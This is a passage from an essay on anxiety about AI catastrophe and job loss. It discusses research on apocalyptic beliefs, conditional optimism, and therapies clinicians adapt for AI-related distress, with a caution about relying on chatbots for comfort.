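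Billet's research suggests that the effect depends on the kind of ending people expect. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, Billet's team thought it was too simple to assume that anyone who expects the world to end will give up on the future. A second-hand summary from Particle.news, *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America*, reports that Americans who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it were more supportive of sweeping action against global threats. If that is right, it counts against Pinker's fear, because humans would also be the cause of an AI catastrophe. But the finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the belief made people want to act.

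Some of these beliefs may be comforting. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. Someone who works on AI safety may have such a role. But a person who expects AI to kill everyone doesn't expect a utopia afterwards, so they may get less comfort from their belief than a religious person would.

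### Advice for people who are afraid

Torres quotes the existential-risk researcher Nick Bostrom, who says the point of studying these risks is not to "wallow in gloom and doom" but to look soberly at what could go wrong and improve our chances. Torres also recommends what the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism, the view that things can go well if people do the necessary work. Someone who accepts this view can take the danger seriously without treating the outcome as settled. It is harder to adopt for someone who thinks the chance of success is tiny or can't see anything useful to do.

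Jo recommends that clinicians start by telling patients that distress is a normal response to rapid change, then explain how coping habits can make it worse. For example, patients who keep searching for AI news to calm themselves may find more alarming stories and become more anxious. Jo suggests putting devices away for set periods and spending the time outdoors, exercising or meeting people.

Some of the other advice fits fear of losing a job better than fear of extinction. In exposure therapy, for example, a patient who avoids AI starts by using it for easy tasks, such as summarizing a document, and learns that this is less frightening than expected. This could help someone who feels left behind at work, but probably not someone who is afraid of a superintelligence.

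Meaning-centred psychotherapy is for people who feel that AI has taken away the purpose of their lives. A therapist helps a patient who thinks "if my job disappears, I become worthless" to also find value in relationships, responsibilities and their own life story. The therapist might ask a patient who fears extinction what makes the coming year worth living even if the decades after it are uncertain, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely the patient thinks extinction is.

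Jo admits that few studies have tested how well these treatments work for AI anxiety. Most research on the condition consists of one-time surveys, often of students or workers, so it can't show how the anxiety changes over time. Clinicians are mostly adapting methods developed for other kinds of distress.

Jo also warns against relying on chatbots for comfort, because they can replace friends, family and professional help. Social contact can protect against stress, and some patients may benefit from group therapy or peer support. Spending time with people who talk about other things may help someone whose friends all expect an AI catastrophe.
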